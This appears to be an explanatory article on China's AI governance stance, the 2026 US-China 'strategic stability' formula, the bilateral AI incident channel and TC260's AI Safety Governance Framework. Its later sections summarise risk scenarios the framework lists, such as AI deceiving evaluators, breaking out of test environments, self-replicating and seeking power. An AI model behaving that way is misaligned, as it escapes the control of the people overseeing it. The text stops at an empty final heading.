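# China's positions on AI governance: "stability, not alignment" and talks with the United States on AI security

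## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the key words mean

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and international agreements that governments use to try to direct artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its dangers. The United States and China lead the development of the most capable AI systems, so an agreement on AI's risks would mean little without both of them. Since 2023 the Chinese government has set out what it wants from such agreements in leaders' speeches, diplomatic papers and technical standards. In May 2026 it also began officially describing its overall ties with Washington as "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the two governments agreed to talk about AI.

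"Stability, not alignment" is an English shorthand for the Chinese position, not an official Chinese phrase. Both "stability" and "alignment" have more than one meaning.

### Two kinds of alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the technical task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. If a company trains a chatbot to refuse help with cyberattacks, but the chatbot helps anyway when a user presents the request as fiction, the company has an alignment problem. Chinese laboratories work on the same task. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutes, lists a benchmark called FLAMES, which researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory use to measure the "value alignment" of Chinese-language models.

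Diplomats also use "alignment" to mean policy alignment, in which two states bring their policies, values or camps into line. A government can refuse this and still want AI alignment. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, favored exchanges with the United States on incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" review and compliance frameworks that Washington defines alone, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In the same article she named loss of control (an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop) among the risks on which the two countries should work together.

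### One word for safety and security

English has separate words for safety (protection from accidents and faults) and security (protection from enemies). Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains.

Translators therefore have to choose, and their choice can mislead. When large Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version promised "AI safety and security". Some Western readers took the pledge as proof that Chinese and Western developers fear the same catastrophes. Alex Colville disputed this in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), because official standards on *anquan* also protect political security, meaning the safety of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rule and the state system. Chinese doctrine places political security at the core of national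 security. For example, the "safety and values" tests on FlagEval, a testing platform from the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, cover both output that would help with a cyberattack and output that "maliciously slanders the CCP".

The balance between these meanings may be shifting. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, found that the Party's stock phrase about safe, reliable and controllable AI used to refer mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. He argues that official usage has since begun to include the dangers that worry AI scientists abroad. Colville thinks outsiders overrate the change. Only the surrounding text can show which danger a Chinese official means by *anquan*.

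### Strategic stability before AI

"Strategic stability" comes from nuclear arms control. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in detail in 1960. If two nuclear powers in a grave crisis can each destroy many of the other's weapons on the ground, whoever fires first loses less. Each side knows this and knows that the other knows it, so each has a reason to fire simply because the other might be about to. The crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, such a reason. In peacetime, the same fear drives states to build more weapons and hide them better. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) treats the two effects as one phenomenon on different timescales. It defines a deterrence relationship as stable when neither party has an incentive to change its force posture out of worry that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

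Negotiators could turn this idea into terms about weapons. In the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), the two governments agreed to remove incentives for a first strike. They would put fewer warheads on each missile, because a missile carrying many is a tempting target, and favor weapons that can survive an attack.

Even then, the term "strategic stability" was imprecise. Washington and Moscow both used it to justify their own aims in the START talks on long-range nuclear arms, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), and the 1991 treaty reflected the American reading. Acton cites a former American negotiator, Edward Warner, who counted three senses: the narrowest concerned first use and arms racing, a broader one the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest peaceful and harmonious relations between states. Many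 Chinese scholars held that strategic stability presupposes balance and symmetry, and that the classic theory could not apply directly to China and a much stronger United States.

The May 2026 formula is near the broad end of Warner's range because it concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance, as Davenport (2026) observed in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

### Fixed wordings

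That formula is a *tifa* (提法), a fixed official wording that Chinese officials and state media are expected to repeat. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) describes how such wordings come about. Party leaders and their advisers argue over policy through internal channels. Once they settle on a policy, they put it into a fixed phrase and release it through speeches, Party documents and newspapers. Officials then show loyalty by repeating the phrase word for word, a practice called *biaotai* (表态).

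Small changes in a tifa can signal large changes in policy. Before 2013, the Party said markets played a "fundamental" role in allocating resources. That year the leadership changed the word to "decisive" to rule out excessive state interference. Officials who disagree with a tifa rarely object in public but may not repeat it, so leaving it out can also be a sign of disagreement.

Wang thinks that counting how often a word appears in a single document reveals little. Analysts made much of *anquan* occurring 91 times in the report to the 20th Party Congress, up from 54 in the previous report. In his view, what matters is whether a phrase comes from the leadership, appears in major Party documents and is taken up by others. Others quickly took up the 2026 formula. Xi Jinping proposed it to President Donald Trump on May 14, and by May 22 CISS, a Tsinghua University institute, had announced its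 director's long journal article on the idea in *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026).

### Who speaks, and with what authority

The China analyst Alice Miller says in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. Xi, who heads both the Party and the state, therefore comes first. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for measures against loss of control and for keeping AI "always under human control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The leadership uses "human control" to mean that people must keep the final say over AI. Just below Xi are the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body.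 Two of them, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, have spoken on AI abroad or to foreign audiences. Ding told the Davos forum in January 2025 that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", as AI Safety in China reported. Speeches at this level set a direction but seldom contain anything specific enough for an engineer or a treaty lawyer to apply.

The Foreign Ministry turns the direction into diplomatic text. It issued China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and it publishes the official accounts of meetings with foreign leaders. Its spokespeople also answer reporters' questions. Their answers put the government's view on record, but often just react to what others have said or done.

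At home the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters more. It is the country's main internet censor, and companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public. Technical standards come largely from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body, and values its AI Safety Governance Framework as a record of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. The framework is voluntary. In February 2024 TC260 also published guidance that encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception by AI systems, but it left that language out when it used the guidance to draft a national standard, which has more authority.

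The Commerce Ministry handles trade and export disputes, so it speaks on AI when chips or market access are at issue. In September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, that is, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The Commerce Ministry rejected the charge as groundless, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, handles *anquan* in the sense of protection against enemies. Within days of the Commerce Ministry's reply, a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Both statements show what Chinese negotiators will have to defend at home, but neither is a negotiating position on AI risk.

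State media have their own ranking. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and Wang places its editorials at the top, followed by articles signed "commentator". Pieces under certain collective pen names also carry weight. On foreign policy, readers watch for "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "Voice of China". Xinhua, the state news agency, carries the official accounts of leaders' meetings. *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* group but ranks well below its parent. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the paper's Chinese edition as hawkish and less authoritative, and a commentary from the Lowy Institute in Sydney treats the paper as a gauge of public opinion that censors allow to be incendiary. Wang cautions that all these rankings are only tendencies.

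Scholars at China's think tanks do not state government policy, but they help shape the debate from which it comes, and they can float specific proposals that no ministry has yet endorsed. For example, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has proposed joint exercises on AI accidents and a shared vocabulary for risk. CISS runs dialogues with American experts and shares many staff with the university's AI governance institute, whose honorary chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Another think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security.

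University scientists speak for themselves, within the limits the Party sets for universities, and they give the bluntest Chinese warnings about AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The MIRI memo lists such remarks alongside Xi's speeches. Both are evidence of concern in China, but only Xi's words oblige officials to act.

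### An editorial and a readout

Chinese texts on AI can differ widely, as two from the weeks before the Washington summit of September 2026 show. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for slowing AI development and keeping advanced chips from China. *Global Times* dismissed the essay in an editorial as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Someone who read only that editorial might have concluded that Beijing saw talk of AI risk as a trap.

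Three days later, a Zhong Sheng commentary in *People's Daily* repeated the grievance and accused Washington of double standards on distillation. It also offered "constructive and professional" discussions, according to The Straits Times' *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026). By September 18, *Global Times* itself had published a column titled *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026). On September 26, both governments published readouts (each side's account of a meeting) that recorded an agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

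The readout matters more than the editorial because it records what the head of state accepted and officials must now carry out, while no one in government has to act on a newspaper's opinion. The editorial was still a fair guide to Chinese resentment over chip controls, which ministries also voice.

Readouts also have to be read with care, because each government writes its own. Davenport noted that after the Beijing summit in May, the White House listed understandings on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. Points that appear in both governments' readouts are the safest evidence of an agreement.

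### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, whose officials attend on instructions and can commit their states. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, retired officials and scientists, who can explore an idea without binding anyone. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the experts, usually in a private capacity, so governments can hear proposals without having to answer them.

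Track 2 talks on AI have been steadier than official ones. CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington had held ten rounds of their dialogue on AI and international security by mid-2024. Chinese and Western scientists also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and have issued joint statements on catastrophic risks. The Chinese and US governments held one round of formal talks in May 2024 and then none for two years. After the Beijing summit, Sun and Zhang (2026) proposed in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability* that governments take the results of the unofficial talks into official ones. Experts can prepare wording that way, but their agreement doesn't mean that either government will adopt it.

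### Main dates

- **October 2023:** China's Foreign Ministry publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **November 2023:** China and the United States sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain.
- **May 2024:** Chinese and American officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Xi and President Joe Biden agree in Lima that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
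- **May 2026:** Xi and Trump endorse the "strategic stability" formula in Beijing and agree to open an AI dialogue.
- **July 2026:** The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) begins its existence in Shanghai.
- **September 2026:** Xi and Trump agree in Washington on a channel for AI incidents and a first round of talks in November.
- **November 2026:** Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.

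## What "stability, not alignment" means and where it comes from

Searches in English, and one in Chinese for the literal rendering 稳定而非对齐, found no official, scholar or journalist who used the phrase "stability, not alignment". Someone may still have used it, but Chinese officials and state media constantly repeat official set phrases (tifa), so one like this would be easy to find. The phrase more likely came from commentators.

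The closest published wording is in the Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit*, which describes China's "resistance to bloc-based alignment" as a defining feature of its recent foreign policy. Alignment there means joining a bloc of countries. Chinese state media don't object to the word itself. A commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) praised "transactional alignment" between China and the United States, meaning deals on trade, farm goods and energy.

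Some Chinese writers do reject alignment in the sense AI researchers use the term. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent's research institute, argues in *Value alignment is a pseudo concept* that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment does not run in only one direction. His essay is one company researcher's criticism, not a statement of official policy.

### The formula and its four parts

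The official formula, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", is well documented. Chinese writers often shorten it to "constructive strategic stability". On May 15, 2026, the day after Xi proposed the formula, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called it the summit's most important political understanding and said it would guide relations "over the next three years and beyond" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). About three years remained in Trump's term, as Hong (2026) pointed out in *Xi-Trump summit*.

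Xi's formula has four parts. *A new vision of China-U.S. relations* (Teng, 2026) quotes their official English wording from the Foreign Ministry's readout, and *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, an edition of the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, reproduces the Chinese.

| Official English | Chinese | Wang Yi's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay | 合作为主的积极稳定 | Neither economy can cut the other out or prosper without it, and exchanges make the relationship more resilient. |
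| Healthy stability with competition within proper limits | 竞争有度的良性稳定 | Competition should be fair, follow rules and not become zero-sum. It should not define the relationship. |
| Constant stability with manageable differences | 分歧可控的常态稳定 | Both sides should keep their policies steady and honor their words. |
| Lasting stability with expectable peace | 和平可期的持久稳定 | Conflict and war are unacceptable. Both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's social systems, core interests and right to development. |

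Only the Chinese wording is fixed and the English translations vary, so an argument that depends on one of the English adjectives is weak. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026), which went online within half an hour of the ministry's own text, has "sound stability with moderate competition" for "healthy stability" and "promises of peace" for "expectable peace".

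The first three parts are general enough for almost any government to accept. The last has conditions, which Wang Yi called "the bottom line". The three communiqués, signed between 1972 and 1982, deal largely with Taiwan. The day after Wang's briefing, a Zhong Sheng commentary in *People's Daily* explained "expectable peace" entirely in terms of Taiwan. It also took a harder line on the part about competition, arguing that rivalry should resemble a track meet rather than a boxing match and that no country should gain an advantage by tying another's hands and feet, an apparent reference to American export controls.

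None of the four parts concerns AI. Wang Yi listed eight fields in which the two countries would have more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, and AI was not among them. He did not mention AI anywhere else in the briefing, although the two presidents had agreed at the same summit to open a dialogue on it.

### Earlier names for the relationship

Beijing has given its relationship with Washington many names. According to Nye's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, the two countries agreed in 1997 to build a "constructive strategic partnership". Beijing dropped the word "partner" after the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft in 2001, and brought it back in 2011. In 2013 Xi pressed for a "new type of major-country relations", which would have recognized China as an equal, but Washington never endorsed it.

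Nye reads the 2026 formula as a downgrade because it is the first to center on stability rather than partnership or cooperation. He also finds that Beijing uses "constructive" and "stable" for troubled relationships. It used both words in 1998 to describe its ties with the European Union, which were recovering from the estrangement after the Tiananmen crackdown, and dropped them as relations improved. Xi used them again with Japan's prime minister in October 2025, a week before a bitter quarrel over her remarks on Taiwan.

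Sun and Zhang call the same formula an advance because Beijing and Washington had never before agreed on how to describe the relationship as a whole. Both accounts can be true, since Xi asked for less than he had in 2013 and this time an American president accepted. But although the older idea of cooperation is no longer in the title, the first of the formula's four parts still makes it "the mainstay", which weakens Nye's case. Semafor overstated the change when it announced a farewell to "win-win cooperation", Xi's earlier catchphrase. Days after the summit, the scholar Diao Daming still used the phrase in a *People's Daily* article explaining the new formula.

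The meaning of "strategic stability" had also widened. Shen Yi of Fudan University, in an interview translated by Tracking People's Daily, said that after the Cold War the threats to strategic stability grew to include cyber operations, missile defense, AI, economic sanctions and "technological blockades". He said the new formula extends the idea to the whole relationship, including trade, supply chains and each side's view of the other's intentions. His Fudan colleague Wu Xinbo drew a sharper contrast with the Cold War, saying that the old stability was "negative" and rested on fear of destruction, while the new one is supposed to rest on cooperation.

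Some Chinese specialists still use the narrower meaning. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China-US strategic stability"), Ding and Jiang (2025) divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability, as nuclear theorists do. They argue that American military AI harms crisis stability by making a pre-emptive nuclear strike more tempting, and arms-race stability by setting off a new competition in weapons. A Chinese text on AI and "strategic stability" may therefore be about nuclear risk alone.

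### Two accounts of one summit

In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on May 17, the two presidents agree to "build a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Only that sentence mentions the formula. The rest covers Iran, North Korea, new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. The fact sheet omits the four parts, Taiwan and AI.

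Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let the White House advertise deals and Beijing a doctrine. In her view, Washington wanted competition calm enough to yield economic and political gains, while Beijing wanted to change the terms in which both countries discuss their relationship.

The agreed text is therefore very short. Both governments endorsed the name of the relationship, but only China published an explanation of it. Wang Yi introduced its four parts with the words "This is how China understands it". Accepting the name does not commit American officials to the view that stability requires respect for China's core interests.

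It is unclear how the phrase got into the American fact sheet. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* assumes that China pushed for it and that the White House took it for diplomatic boilerplate, which is a plausible guess. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the phrase on May 30 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, and Chinese state media reported his words with approval, according to Nye.

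By September the Chinese version was longer. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson now described the relationship as resting on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Fairness and reciprocity were the White House's conditions from May, and Trump has long presented the trade deficit as a matter of fairness. "Respect" is Beijing's condition, and Wang Yi had already said that it covers China's political system, its core interests and its right to develop. Beijing conceded little by adopting the American words, since *People's Daily* had described the trade talks in May as proceeding in a spirit of 平等、尊重、互惠, or equality, respect and *huhui*, which can mean either "mutual benefit" or "reciprocity".

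### How AI became part of the formula

At first the AI dialogue and the formula were separate results of one summit. AI Safety in China reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements. Chinese scholars soon connected the dialogue and the formula. On May 22, Sun and Zhang named AI governance as one of the fields in which the two countries could build stability. Three days later, a Fudan research center published *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which treated the formula and the new attention to AI as results of the same meeting.

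The Chinese government itself linked the AI dialogue to strategic stability on September 28, days after Xi's visit to Washington. Asked whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel. He added that China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through the AI dialogue, which he called "integral to the vision" of constructive strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

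This wording gives the dialogue some protection inside the Chinese system, because officials have to show that they are carrying out the leaders' formula and can now do so by holding AI talks. It also ties the talks to the rest of the China-US relationship. Wang Yi had said in May that Taiwan affects all of that relationship, and Shen Yi had said that every kind of cooperation would suffer if the Taiwan question got out of control. On Guo's description, that would include the AI dialogue.

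Some Western advice is the opposite. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times column published that month, argued that AI talks must be insulated from the rest of the economic contest because existential risks should not become bargaining chips. That is hard to do once one side has declared the talks part of the overall relationship. Guo did not threaten to suspend them over other disputes, but his wording would let a later spokesperson justify doing so.

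He did not say what the dialogue should cover. Xinhua's report of his answer includes nothing about how to train or test an AI system.

### Rivalry without convergence

The plainest reading of "stability, not alignment" is that Beijing wants to manage its rivalry with Washington without making the two countries' policies more alike. Wang Yi's explanation directly supports this reading, since he asked each side to respect the other's social system and development path. Shen Yi said that stable relations cannot rest on "the fantasy of one side changing the other side", referring to the years when, by his account, the United States tried to shape China through markets and institutions.

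Experts in both countries have made similar arguments about AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. According to an editor's note to the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can help the two countries manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has said that the two states need not share AI policies. In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), the American scholar Samm Sacks said that a formal agreement or consensus "may be near impossible", but that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

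The Trump administration does not demand convergence either. On November 10 Bessent said that the two countries' approaches would not always converge and that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). If "stability, not alignment" means only accepting such differences, it describes the White House's position almost as well as Beijing's. It contrasts more sharply with the views of those in the West who want China to accept common rules for AI developers.

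Beijing does ask for one large change in American policy, on Taiwan. Wu Xinbo said that China's specific demands were an end to US arms sales to Taiwan and clear opposition to Taiwanese independence. Beijing therefore rejects convergence on political systems and technology rules but insists that Washington move toward the Chinese position on Taiwan.

### Non-interference and blame

Nye takes stability to mean mainly that each side pursues its own course without interference, which in practice requires Washington to hold back while China continues building up its economy and armed forces. If the United States later imposes a tariff or an export control, or sells arms to Taiwan, Beijing can also use the formula to accuse Washington of breaking a relationship its own president had endorsed. The German Marshall Fund's article makes a similar case and predicts threats and retaliation as well as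 accusations, so the formula might reduce stability.

Chinese commentary supports this interpretation well. Shen Yi, in remarks published within days of the summit, said that the United States cannot speak of stability while "broadening the concept of national security on technology issues" or applying unilateral economic pressure. His statement comes close to listing future violations. Wang Yi was more careful, telling both sides to honor their words without saying what would count as a breach.

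Non-interference doesn't explain everything in the formula, because two states that merely left each other alone would not need cooperation as their mainstay or a dialogue on AI. The formula also lets Beijing assign blame but doesn't require it to.

An early test came in November. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced interim rules that further restricted China's access to advanced chips. This gave Beijing an occasion to declare the relationship broken, but the Chinese account of the meeting called relations "generally stable", according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. Xi spoke of managing differences before they escalate, and warned of a major setback in relations only when discussing Taiwan. This suggests that a new chip control alone is not enough to make Beijing declare the relationship broken, though one restrained readout does not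 refute Nye, who wrote that Beijing would choose the moment.

### Buying time

Ryan Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, focuses more on why Beijing wants calm than on what the formula means. He argues that Chinese leaders still regard strategic competition as permanent and want to keep the peace while giving up as little as possible and making China more self-reliant. They have grown more confident since Trump retreated from his 2025 trade war. They also expect American policy to harden again, perhaps under the president who takes office in January 2029. Both give them reason to want a few years of calm.

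Hass's evidence is mostly how China has behaved. Trump praised Xi throughout the May visit and got no compliments in return. Beijing publicly rejected his talk of a "G2", in which the two countries would lead the world together. It committed to buying 200 Boeing aircraft when observers had expected 500. A government hoping for a lasting reconciliation would probably have been more generous.

The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo has openly given the same motive, saying that if the formula holds for three years, it "wins time and space for our development". He also expected commercial pressure to make Washington loosen its technology restrictions, but the November chip rules did not support that forecast.

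Hass thinks the United States and China are both buying time. The United States wants to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths, and China wants to make its own aircraft and high-end chips. Before the Beijing summit, a senior US official described stability as a low but durable floor under the relationship. The Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability* adds that the Trump team wanted to use the time to build American leverage. Both governments therefore have a reason to prefer modest AI arrangements that reduce the danger of an accident without slowing their own developers. On September 9, Hass saw no effort to develop a joint agenda on matters such as AI guardrails. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month is a small step in that direction.

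### Regulated coexistence

Hong reads the formula as an attempt at "regulated coexistence under conditions of persistent rivalry". On this view, Beijing accepts that competition will continue and wants both governments to state its limits, so that later disputes take place within an agreed framework. Sun and Zhang call the goal "institutionalized stability", meaning stability that is more durable than the goodwill after a summit. They propose regular channels for communication and crisis management, including on military AI and the misuse of AI by non-state groups. Beijing Review (2026) reported a similar view from the American China scholar David Shambaugh, who said that "strategic stability" in Beijing's usage means "predictability in competition".

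This interpretation fits the official text best. It accounts for the cooperation, the limits on competition and the stress on steady policy, and Wang Yi called peaceful coexistence the two countries' "biggest common denominator". But Beijing is less willing to call the two countries rivals than Hong's summary implies. Wang also said that competition should not define the relationship, and Diao Daming rejected strategic competition as a starting point for policy.

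Nobody has said where the formula's "proper limits" of competition lie. Chinese commentators imply that a ban on chip sales would exceed them, but the White House has never accepted the limits. Hong warned that a phrase in a readout does not create a durable framework, and she doubted that the American bureaucracy would adopt Beijing's language. She also wrote that Washington had not publicly endorsed the formula, but the White House fact sheet made that claim out of date on the day her article first appeared. The fact sheet includes the label but not the limits, so her broader doubt still stands.

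Regulated coexistence on AI would require governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly and to whom. The September agreement on an incident channel is a first step. When Bessent described the plans in November, he did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".

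### Crisis management or technical alignment

The formula itself doesn't support a stronger reading of the shorthand, in which "alignment" has its technical meaning. On that reading, Beijing cares about containing the damage when an AI system causes a crisis, and much less about making such systems reliably do what people intend. But the formula doesn't mention AI, let alone AI alignment, and Guo's September statement added the dialogue to it without adding any technical content.

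Support would have to come from other sources. Strong evidence would be an official text that ranked emergency response above work on the models themselves, or a negotiating record in which China accepted a hotline but refused to discuss how to test models.

Some facts do support that view. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the concrete proposal before the Washington summit was a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, wrote that Chinese policymakers worry more about AI's political and social effects than about machines escaping human control, which they think is still far off. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, The Korea Times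 reported.

*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in The Indian Express, says that the United States proposed the notification system. China's acceptance therefore shows that it is willing to manage crises, but not that it prefers crisis management to technical work.

Other evidence points against the stronger interpretation. Version 3.0 of TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework names models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, which are central worries of AI alignment researchers. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. According to MIRI, Xi coupled measures against loss of control with early warning and emergency response in his July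 speech, so he wanted both prevention and crisis management.

The plans for the dialogue go beyond a hotline. Bessent said both sides expected to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator's control, could be among the most valuable results of US-China talks. Learning to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it, so he calls such discussions "delicate but doable". So far the detail comes from the American side. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, as HotNews.ro reported it, included Xi's call for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but nothing about testing.

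Exchanging test methods is still not alignment research, because a test can show that a model evades control but not how to train one that won't. The plans Bessent described didn't include joint alignment research either, so its absence from the talks is not evidence of a Chinese preference.

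## Which AI risks Beijing names, and where loss of control ranks

Chinese officials warn about loss of control. It has been in the country's main catalog of AI risks since 2024, and Xi Jinping raised it in a speech in July 2026. But the catalog has dozens of other entries, from false answers to foreign export controls, and the minister of state security did not include loss of control in the list of six risks he published in September.

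### Three versions of the Framework

Beijing lists AI risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued in a new version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Framework is voluntary, but regulators can judge companies against it during inspections, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told the state broadcaster CCTV.

TC260 released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, to carry out the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English edition in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It already included a loss-of-control scenario in which the committee would not rule out that a future system might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping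 human control*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* groups this scenario with AI's indirect effects, such as lost jobs, data centers' electricity use and students' loss of creativity from relying on AI too much. By that article's account, the first version was closer to a declaration of goals than a working manual.

Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025, with finer risk classes and principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's summary. TC260 also made the loss-of-control scenario more specific. In the new version, an AI system's intelligence might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap, after which the system acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. The committee added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle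 was meant to guard against threats to human survival and described AI "breaking loose", The Straits Times reported.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's constant attention to information content. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), TC260 has acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe by helping malicious people build weapons of mass destruction, or by evading its creators and gathering resources to copy itself. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said that Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but had not made up their minds about it. He was describing the period before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking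 abilities.

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity awareness week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical center of the CAC among the drafters. Wen said the main change was its attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user rather than only answer questions. Agents and robots now have their own entries. Version 3.0 also includes an appendix on managing agents and a scale of five risk grades, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*.

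### How version 3.0 sorts risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has three classes of risk:

- **Inherent risks** are flaws in the technology itself: in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
- **Application risks** arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in use.
- **Derivative risks** are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to the possibility that AI escapes human control.

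Only the last class explicitly mentions escape from human control, but the other two include warning signs of it, such as a model deceiving its evaluators (an inherent risk) or an agent launching a cyberattack nobody ordered (an application risk). Counting only the entries that use the words "loss of control" would therefore understate how much of the document concerns it.

TC260 also classes supply cutoffs as an inherent risk, which few Western safety researchers would do. It wrote that certain countries use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off others' supply of chips, software and services. An American official would see this as trade policy, but in Chinese usage it is a matter of *anquan*, because a developer that cannot replace its chips cannot keep its systems running safely.

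In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The principles that follow include work on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. They also make promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", so TC260 did not intend the warning as an argument for slowing down.

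### Xi's warning in Shanghai

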